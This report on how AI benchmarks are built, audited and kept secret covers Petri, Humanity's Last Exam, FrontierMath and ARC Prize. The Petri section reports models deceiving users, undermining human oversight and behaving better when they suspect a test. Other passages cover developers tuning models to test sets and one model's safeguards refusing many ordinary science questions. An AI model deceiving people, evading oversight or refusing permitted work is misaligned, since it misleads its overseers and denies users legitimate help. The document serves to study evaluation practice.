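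Inspect Evals uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to check that each new submission runs, is described accurately and contains safe code. A failed check blocks the submission until the author fixes the fault or a maintainer waives it, and authors can appeal. An Anthropic product therefore screens tests that people may later run on Anthropic's models. This conflict of interest is minor, since the checks concern technical faults and a person can overrule them. A more serious weakness is that a test can pass every check and still measure nothing useful.

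### Petri, a safety tool that a developer gave away

Developers also release tools they built to look for bad behaviour in their own models. In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, which it designed to automate most of the work of investigating a behaviour such as deception. Researchers used to do this work by building a realistic situation by hand, running the model in it, reading the transcripts and adding up the results.

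The researcher starts with a seed instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to test whether the model hides a mistake from its manager. A second model, the auditor, invents the situation. It writes messages to the model under test, provides imaginary tools such as an email program, and makes up their output. If a conversation isn't revealing anything useful, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour, so that people can read the worst cases first.

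Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial with 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. The auditor got models to deceive users, undermine human oversight and help with misuse. The trial searched for examples, so it does not measure how often the models would do these things in normal use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* recommends a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for repeatable measurements of one behaviour.

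Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research. The Decoder reported that Petri was also used in the exchange of safety tests between Anthropic and OpenAI.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which can run a test with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in a real product. Outsiders have these only if the developer publishes or shares them, so the same free tool can give the developer a more realistic test than anyone else gets.

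In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Allaire, who led the work on Inspect at AISI, is one of Meridian's founders. Anthropic said it made the change because people would trust the results more if no AI company controlled the tool. The handover prevents Anthropic from quietly dropping a scenario that embarrasses it, but it doesn't make every result neutral, because whoever runs Petri chooses the auditor and the judge, and either may be a model from the company under test.

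### Why one benchmark can give two scores

Two people can run the same benchmark on the same model and get very different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases.

| Benchmark | Model | First implementation | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, % correct | LLaMA 65B | HELM: 63.7 | lm-evaluation-harness: 48.8 |
| WikiText, perplexity | Llama-2-7B | Per token: 5.47 | Per word: 8.79 |
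| WikiText, perplexity | OPT-6.7B | Per token: 10.86 | Per word: 12.29 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, % correct | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent: 51.1 | Claude Code: 42.2 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, % correct | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent: 42.2 | Claude Code: 77.8 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and evaluation software can determine a model's answer in different ways. HELM, a framework from Stanford University, has the model write an answer and compares it with the correct one. On multiple-choice tasks, lm-evaluation-harness instead calculates how probable the model finds each option and picks the highest. Some implementations use the probability of an option's full text, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If the right answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. A wrong answer of two tokens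 at 0.5 each has a probability of 0.25, so the software picks it, even if the model would have written the correct letter when asked.

The WikiText figures differ because of a single division. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Here $L$ is the model's total prediction error over the text (the sum of its negative log probabilities) and $N$ is the length of the text. Some programs count length in tokens, others in words. Batzner and colleagues report that $L$ is the same under both counts, so the ratio of the two logarithms gives the number of tokens per word:

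$$\frac{\ln 8.79}{\ln 5.47} \approx 1.28$$

For OPT-6.7B it is about 1.05. Llama splits the text into more tokens, so each one is easier to predict and Llama's score per token looks better. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's if the program counts tokens, but only 1.4 times Llama's if it counts words. Words are the better unit for comparing the two models because $N$ is then the same for both.

The last two rows of the table are the most troubling for anyone who wants to rank models. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by 9 points with one agent harness and loses by 36 with the other. The harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by a similar amount, but on CORE-Bench Hard it also changes which model comes first.

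Evaluations run with the same software can still produce different results. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of HELM's benchmarks on three models and compared their results with HELM's published records, question by question. On one benchmark, the rows of the source data had changed order, so the two runs had drawn different questions. On another, the published answers from the model Pythia were all blank and had scored zero, but in the rerun Pythia wrote answers and a few were right. On a third, about 92% of the scores agreed, and random variation in the models' answers probably explains the differences.

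### A common format for results

Readers could judge such differences more easily if every score came with a record of how the tester produced it. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, built Every Eval Ever for this purpose. It consists of a standard format for results and a public database that anyone can add to. Each record shows who ran the test and whether they were the model's developer or an independent party. It also shows which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and how they calculated the score. It can include the model's answer to every question.

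Contributors submit records through pull requests. Software checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, and a maintainer reviews the submission. The project supplies converters for HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, so users of those tools don't have to fill in the fields by hand. The database keeps both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, each with the name of the harness that produced it, because the maintainers do not decide which of two valid results is correct. If a record turns out to be wrong, the maintainers mark it as retracted but leave it in place so that others can still check research that relied on it.

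By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Most of the records lack detail, because contributors copied many of them from papers and leaderboards that had left it out. 98% of the records don't show which service or company's servers ran the model. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A common format cannot recover information that the original tester never published, but it makes the gaps easy to count, and a developer that leaves a field blank can no longer claim that there was nowhere to put the information.

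### How much influence open code gives outsiders

Open code lets outsiders check results and adapt tests without asking permission. Outsiders could rerun HELM's benchmarks and find the blank answers, and AISI could adapt Petri to study its own question.

Outsiders gain much less influence over training and release. OpenAI kept control of those decisions with OpenAI Evals, so a contributor whose test exposed a serious fault had to hope that someone there would take an interest. Many staff probably did, since people improving a model need hard tests, and OpenAI offered GPT-4 access to get them. But a developer can also train a model to pass a contributed test without fixing similar faults.

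Petri gives outsiders a better chance of affecting a developer's decisions, because Anthropic uses it on each new Claude model. An improvement that Meridian Labs accepts from a volunteer may change a test that Anthropic runs on its next model. Anthropic still decides whether to install the new version, which scenarios to run and how bad a result must be to delay a release. Once the model is public, outsiders can run Petri on it themselves, but they can only compare their results properly with Anthropic's if the company reports its seed instructions, settings and the models it used as auditor and judge.

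## Benchmarks written by many contributors

Benchmarks can draw on hundreds of outside contributors. The organisers usually put out a public call for tasks and offer a reward, such as co-authorship of the paper. They use software to test the submissions on current models and reject those the models can already do, and experts review the rest. Outsiders sometimes audit the benchmark after its release, and in some well-known benchmarks they have found that a large share of the answers are wrong or disputed.

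### Three calls for tasks

BIG-bench, from 2022, was an early project on this scale. About 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, which they submitted for public review on GitHub. The organisers asked for tasks that seemed too hard for the models of the time, and contributors became co-authors of the paper.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Phan, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the best models scored above 90% on older benchmarks such as MMLU, which made the models hard to tell apart. They wanted questions with one clear answer that nobody could quickly look up. One asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a certain bone supports in a hummingbird. Nearly 1,000 experts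 contributed, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

The organisers first put each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this test. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and the organisers and a second group of experts chose the final set. Contributors with an accepted question became co-authors. The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. After the release, they invited the public to report errors.

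Terminal-Bench 2.0, the current version according to *COMPOSITE-STEM* (Waters, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and data processing. For each task, a contributor supplies the starting files, a program that checks the result, and a solution that passes the check. The organisers can run that solution to prove that the task is possible, which is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion. Running it would not, however, expose an incomplete instruction, such as the missing file location described earlier.

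### Why screening concentrates wrong answers

If a contributor to a benchmark writes a wrong answer in the answer key, a model's correct answer will not match it. The screening software records this as a failure, so the question passes screening as a hard one.

Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong keys. All 50 survive the screen. The models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, so only 95 of those survive. The share of wrong keys in the final set is

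$$\frac{50}{50 + 95} \approx 34\%.$$

The contributors were right 95% of the time, and a third of the benchmark is wrong. In general, if a share $e$ of submissions have wrong keys and a share $s$ of sound questions survive, the final share of wrong keys is

$$w = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)s}.$$

| Wrong keys among submissions | 50% of sound questions survive | 30% survive | 10% survive | 5% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
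| 1% | 2% | 3% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 27% | 53% | 69% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. They solve more of the sound questions, so fewer of those stay in the benchmark, and the share of questions with wrong answer keys rises even if contributors are as careful as before.

The calculation assumes that no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the contributor. But models share some common human mistakes, and on a multiple-choice question they can pick the contributor's wrong option by chance, so the screen will remove some wrong keys. The calculation also assumes that contributors don't correct their keys after reading the models' answers, and that reviewers catch no errors afterwards. If reviewers removed half of the wrong keys and no sound questions, the share in the example would fall from 34% to 21%. Prizes, however, can add flawed questions,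 because a contributor who keeps rewording a question until the models fail may end up with one that has no clear answer.

About 19% of the attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those got past the models, they would make up about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. This is a rough guide, since nobody knows the true error rate among the attempts, and one contributor could try several versions of the same question.

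### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on it. It then had one of its agents and independent experts check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

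*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes a question that asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but only five atoms of it have ever existed, all in laboratories, and chemists predict that it would be a solid. FutureHouse also found papers on the Earth's noble gases that do not count it. Another question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment, and the official answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the American standard to mean that this limit applies only to vials and that the pharmacist should use an ampule immediately. An independent expert supported this reading.

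FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Contributors needed questions that models got wrong, while reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes, even though the questions were supposed to need a doctorate.

FutureHouse's 29% figure measures conflict with the literature, which is not quite the same as error, because a specialist can be right where a published paper is wrong. FutureHouse also had a stake in the result, since an agent that relies on the literature will do badly on questions whose answers contradict the literature, but the examples it gives are convincing.

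The exam's organisers responded with a new expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, as in a method close to FutureHouse's. The organisers argued that such disagreement is normal in difficult benchmarks and that doctors often disagree about complex cases. This is a fair defence of the contributors, but the organisers had promised answers that were "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and a question on which specialists disagree doesn't meet that standard, even if the listed answer is correct.

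The largest audit came from Alibaba, a Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, several models tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The experts marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

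It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of the exam is wrong. The revised group includes questions where only the explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect anyone's score. The test results allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and also reported results for only those items where they had changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed items and 9.95 points on the whole set. If everything else stayed the same, the changed items make up

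$$\frac{9.95}{38.04} \approx 26\%$$

of the set. The gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 give the same figure. Some of these changes only mended notation, so fewer than 26% had wrong keys, but the uncertain questions probably hide more.

| Who checked | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, with an AI agent and experts | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
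| The exam's organisers, with experts | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | 18% |
| The same | The same | A single expert disagrees | 25% |
| Alibaba, with experts and models | All 2,500 | Auditors could not pass it unchanged | 73% |
| The same | Text-only questions | Auditors changed the question or answer | About 26% (calculated from scores) |

The auditors' judgement is also sometimes open to dispute. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. It asks how often the target accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because the two steps use different calculations on the chip and round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct in theory, though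 an engineer could still defend the original answer.

Correcting the errors raised the scores of all seven models in the published results by about 8 to 12 points. Their ranking stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Alibaba's own model gained 8.2 points, less than most, so there is no sign that the company corrected the exam in its own favour.

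The errors also affected Phan and colleagues' finding that models give wrong answers with high confidence. They based this on calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the questions that Alibaba repaired, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Some of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the original answer key marked wrong.

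### The Leipzig mathematics workshop

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians built a hard benchmark in the spring of 2026, with more safeguards against wrong answer keys. They wrote 100 research-level questions, mostly during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute. The institute paid for the models and for visitors' travel and accommodation, but nobody was paid for writing questions.

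Each contributor entered a question and its answer, and five models tried to solve it without seeing the answer. The question could go forward if no more than three models succeeded. The contributor then had to write a full solution with references, and several people found mistakes in their own answers while doing this. Many also revised their questions after reading the models' responses.

Of the final 100 questions, 59 were solved by at least one of the five models. A stricter rule that rejected every question a model could solve would have removed all 59 and kept any question with a wrong answer key. The looser rule also gave the organisers evidence that answers were correct, because when a model that hasn't seen the answer arrives at the same complicated formula as the author, the formula is probably right.

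The organisers then audited the questions in three stages:

- All contributors could see every question along with the models' answers and solutions. The discussions led to corrections, including some of major errors.
- After the workshop, a language model reviewed each submission for typos, gaps and faulty reasoning. It flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. After emails with the authors, the organisers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed 3.
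- Authors checked their questions again if no model had solved them after several rounds of testing.

During those rounds the authors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

The last stage focuses on unsolved questions, where wrong answer keys are most likely. Its weakness is that people checked their own work. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, it also misses faulty questions that models pass.

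The benchmark soon stopped being hard for the best models. In May the best model solved 44 questions in a single attempt, and no model solved 41 of the questions. By late September two models had reached 91, and only one question had not been solved in any round. The later models could search the web and run code, which the earlier ones could not, so part of the increase comes from the change of harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with code and 68 without it, although it also ran at a higher effort setting when it had code.

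This rapid progress makes the benchmark less useful for ranking the best models, but it is good evidence that the answer key is correct. In September, at least two model configurations matched the author's answer on 96 of the 100 questions. Few benchmarks have such strong evidence for theirs. FrontierMath, written by paid specialists, had errors in 42% of its problems.

### Incomplete review in BioEVAL

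*BioEVAL* tests models on bioengineering. Twenty-two research groups in North America, Europe and Asia wrote its 608 items, which consist of 380 multiple-choice questions, 218 tasks where a model writes a scientific paper's abstract, and 10 questions about images. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) included a field only if at least two groups worked in it, so that groups could check one another's questions. But they tested 21 models before completing that review. By then, the head of each group had checked the group's own questions, and a central team had looked for duplicates, missing explanations and faulty answer keys.

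The organisers later audited the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly. Experts from the participating groups voted on each question without knowing how the models had done.

| | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest questions | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 easiest questions | 15 | 5 | 0 |

16 of the 20 hardest questions needed a change, compared with 5 of the 20 easiest. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 such audits. Reviewers often blamed unclear wording, such as "least important", or found more than one answer that an expert could defend.

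This supports the reasoning behind the calculation above. BioEVAL kept questions that models could answer, so its hard and easy questions came from the same contributors under the same rules. If the organisers had kept only the questions that nearly every model failed, most of the benchmark would have needed repair.

Ye and colleagues withheld the 21 faulty questions and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90%. If it had missed all 16 faulty hard questions, its score on the original set would have been about 86%. Nobody has audited the other 340 questions this way. If they need changes as often as the easiest ones did, about 85 of them are faulty. The organisers plan to review every question before testing in future versions, although this takes longer.

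### What many contributors add

Many contributors can bring expertise that a single laboratory could not easily find, such as knowledge of Palmyrene, hummingbird bones and biosensors. A wide range of questions can also reveal differences in performance that an overall score does not show. In BioEVAL, nearly all models did worse on questions about designing or interpreting experiments than on questions about established concepts. Specialists can also write very hard tasks. Waters and colleagues collected 70 science tasks from 20 contributors, and the best of four models solved 21% of them.

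The people who answer a call for questions are not a representative sample of their field. In the Leipzig benchmark, 36 questions involve algebraic geometry, 3 involve number theory and 1 involves probability theory. This mix reflects the interests of the people the organisers invited, so a score of 91% describes how well a model does on their kind of mathematics. Waters and colleagues recruited mainly people who had already written questions for Humanity's Last Exam and similar benchmarks. A project can therefore attract many experts and still draw on a narrow group. Gaps in language coverage are even harder to fill, which is one reason African researchers have built their own benchmarks. In BioEVAL, only a few groups wrote the questions for each field, so a low score in one field may mean that models are weak there or that those groups wrote confusing questions.

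Questions that require rare expertise are also hard to check. Alibaba's auditors repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could settle on a correct answer. In engineering and the humanities, they could neither confirm nor reject about three-quarters of the explanations for questions they had not accepted as written. The exam's error rate in those subjects is still unknown.

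People who know a subject well may not know how to write good test questions about it. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against rules that teachers follow, such as having exactly one right answer and making the wrong options plausible. Flaws were more common in questions written by crowdworkers or machines than in those from real school and university exams. These results are approximate, because the best models agreed with human judges on about 80% of the writing rules, while a program that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 74%. The paper also surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

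Repairs can introduce new errors. A language model wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Balepur and colleagues found that some questions now had several correct answers. Repairs also leave more versions of a benchmark in use. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions from the exam. Alibaba published another, so a score on Humanity's Last Exam means little unless the developer names the version.

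Contributors also get less reward for maintaining a benchmark than for writing one. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam went to people who wrote questions, and Alibaba has left its 689 uncertain questions for volunteers to resolve. Even a benchmark with no errors goes out of date. The Leipzig questions have been public since June 2026, and the papers behind many of them are gradually appearing online. Stump and colleagues expect this alone to raise later models' scores, and say it may already have helped the models they tested in September.

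## Secret test questions and who holds them

FutureHouse and Alibaba were able to audit Humanity's Last Exam because its organisers had put the questions and answers online. But developers can also train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Keeping questions secret reduces this contamination, but outsiders then have to trust that the answers are right and that no developer has seen the questions. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, had problems with both the accuracy of its answers and the secrecy of its questions.

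### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize keeps its puzzles at three levels of secrecy. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the numbers for its current benchmark of puzzle games.

| Set | Games | Who receives them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Showing what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Developers' servers, during tests | Scoring commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | A few trusted partners | ARC Prize's competition |

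The semi-private set exists because companies do not hand over their best models. To test one, ARC Prize sends each puzzle to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answer. If the company stores what it receives, an employee could find the puzzle, or an automatic process could add it to the next model's training data. ARC Prize keeps the correct solution, but a skilled person or a better model can often work it out.

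In the competition, teams submit their software and the organisers run it, so the organisers don't have to give the teams the puzzles. During the 2025 contest, teams could see their scores on semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) used the fully private ones only once, after the contest closed, so that nobody could tune an entry to them by trial and error.

ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to agree not to retain its puzzles. It also keeps web search off, because a model's search query could put a puzzle on the internet. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping everything that users sent to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, to catch misuse and cyberattacks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this overrode existing agreements not to retain data. Because of this safety measure, ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on the model, according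 to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in September Anthropic offered customers a new system with privacy equal to zero retention.

### Training for a test without seeing it

A developer can prepare for secret puzzles if they closely resemble the public ones. It can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. Doing this millions of times covers most of what the secret set might contain. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

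The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are grids of numbers, and people see each number as a colour. ARC Prize's prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention the benchmark, but the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. It could have learned the colour code from public puzzles, so this is good evidence that it knew the format, but not that any secret puzzle had leaked.

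ARC-AGI-3's designers published few of its games and deliberately made the private ones different. But the format is public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Claude Opus 5 for it. Opus 5 led ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 with 30.2%, but it only matched Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on Witness, a private benchmark of similar games.

ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private puzzles to detect leaks. If models once did better on the public puzzles and the gap closes, the semi-private ones may have leaked. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder. In its April 2026 paper, the foundation described the public ARC-AGI-3 games as much easier than the private ones. Its current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. There may be a good reason for the change, but outsiders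 can't check it because they can't play the semi-private games.

### Who knew about FrontierMath's funding

In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Job advertisements quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online editors.

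OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owned 300 problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

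Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its model o3 with a FrontierMath score of over 25%. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say there who owned the problems or who could see them.

The LessWrong post made this a public controversy in January 2025. Six contributors told the mathematician Carina Hong that they had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from naming the funder or revealing its access, and that Epoch should have refused those terms. Epoch, which had told only some contributors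 that an AI company was paying, later acknowledged that it could at least have told all of them.

Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing this set. Epoch later said in its formal statement that OpenAI would receive the set's 50 questions but not their solutions.

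Even a written promise not to train on the problems would not stop a developer from tuning a model to the test, as several people pointed out in the discussion. The developer could run each experimental version of the model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was honest but said Epoch could not vouch for it. OpenAI's access was also unfair to its competitors, who could not use the same problems to measure their own progress.

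### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI's higher score might be due to a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

The change in the problem set probably explains only part of the gap. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on the smaller set means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all of those problems and o3 failed every new one, it would still have scored $45/290 \approx 15.5\%$.

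Computing power probably mattered more. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that when Mark Chen of OpenAI announced the result, he said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's announcement also included a lower score that matched Epoch's later measurement. The same thing happened with the smaller o3-mini. A commenter from Epoch wrote in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had announced one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Epoch measured 11%, and the commenter doubted that the public could get the higher performance.

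OpenAI had also changed o3. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the released version was better optimised for speed and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The results on ARC-AGI-1 support this explanation. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the preview version scored 76% on that test with less computing power and 88% with more, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting.

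These explanations make an invented score unlikely, but the 25% described a system that customers could not buy. Epoch's test also couldn't show whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290. Scores on the 50 withheld solutions alone would be better evidence, though not very sensitive. If o3 really solved 25% of all problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 250 open problems and the 50 withheld ones would be

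$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}.$$

The gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level, so a smaller unfair advantage could easily go undetected.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes. Tier 4 is a later set of especially hard research problems.

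| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

In 2024, Epoch reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correction. The later review found roughly eight times as many. Peer reviewers had checked every problem before release, so they must have missed many errors, which is understandable when a single problem can take a specialist days.

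If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, and a model that scored 10% would have solved about 15% of the problems with correct answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, although the ranking stayed similar. The original benchmark had understated leading models' mathematical ability for a year and a half. Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

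Independent researchers could not check most of FrontierMath the way FutureHouse had checked Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI could inspect most of the original 300 problems, but its competitors had to accept Epoch's marking. Epoch deserves credit for rechecking the test and publishing an embarrassing result, but readers had to rely on it being willing to do so.

### How outside scorers work

Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test models from many companies and publish the results. They can usually pay for access to a released model like any other customer. Some developers also give them access before release, as when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch. Early access lets an evaluator publish on launch day, but the developer decides how long the evaluator has to test. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort because the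 testing period was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

Evaluators choose their own test settings. On FrontierMath, Epoch lets a model run Python programs and use up to a million tokens per problem, and it publishes the prompt and code. The choice was harder for Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked many scientific questions, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its score combined the two models' results. Vals AI published one score that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 ranked second with 93% when the older model's answers were included and 94th with 56% when refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's method is better because readers can see both how well the product performs and how much of that comes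 from Fable 5.

Funding for these tests comes from several sources, including the companies being tested. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch now discloses this funding and OpenAI's exclusive access beside the results. ARC Prize relies on donations, including from five AI labs (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize names its donors, gives them no access to secret puzzles, and bars staff with a personal interest in a lab from decisions about testing it. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are businesses, so readers also need to know whether their customers include the developers they rank.

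Cost limits what a nonprofit can test. Under its policy, ARC Prize caps spending at $10,000 per run and doesn't average repeated runs. That cap seems inconsistent with *ARC-AGI-3*, which says fully testing a leading reasoning model costs tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, the foundation stops a model on any level after five times as many actions as the median person needs. It should explain how it applies the spending cap, since extra spending can raise a score.

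### Partial remedies

A held-out subset works better if the developer sees neither the questions nor the solutions before the test, and if the subset is large. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles and 120 fully private ones (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Even with 120 puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

Replacing the questions limits the damage from a leak. ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year, but this is expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, it set up its own game studio and had ten members of the public try each game. Every new version also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

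Published samples show readers what a test is like. Epoch has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, and anyone can read models' attempts at them. A random sample could also reveal a high error rate. If 42% of problems are faulty, the chance that ten random ones are all sound is $0.58^{10}$, or about 0.4%. This only works if someone checks the ten carefully, and a sample the organisers pick by hand might have fewer errors than the rest.

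Outside auditors could examine secret questions under a confidentiality agreement. ARC Prize has a panel of academics that reviews its methods and security but does not check every result. For a benchmark like FrontierMath, auditors would need to solve a random sample of the questions without seeing the official solutions, because people who read a plausible solution can easily overlook a mistake in it.

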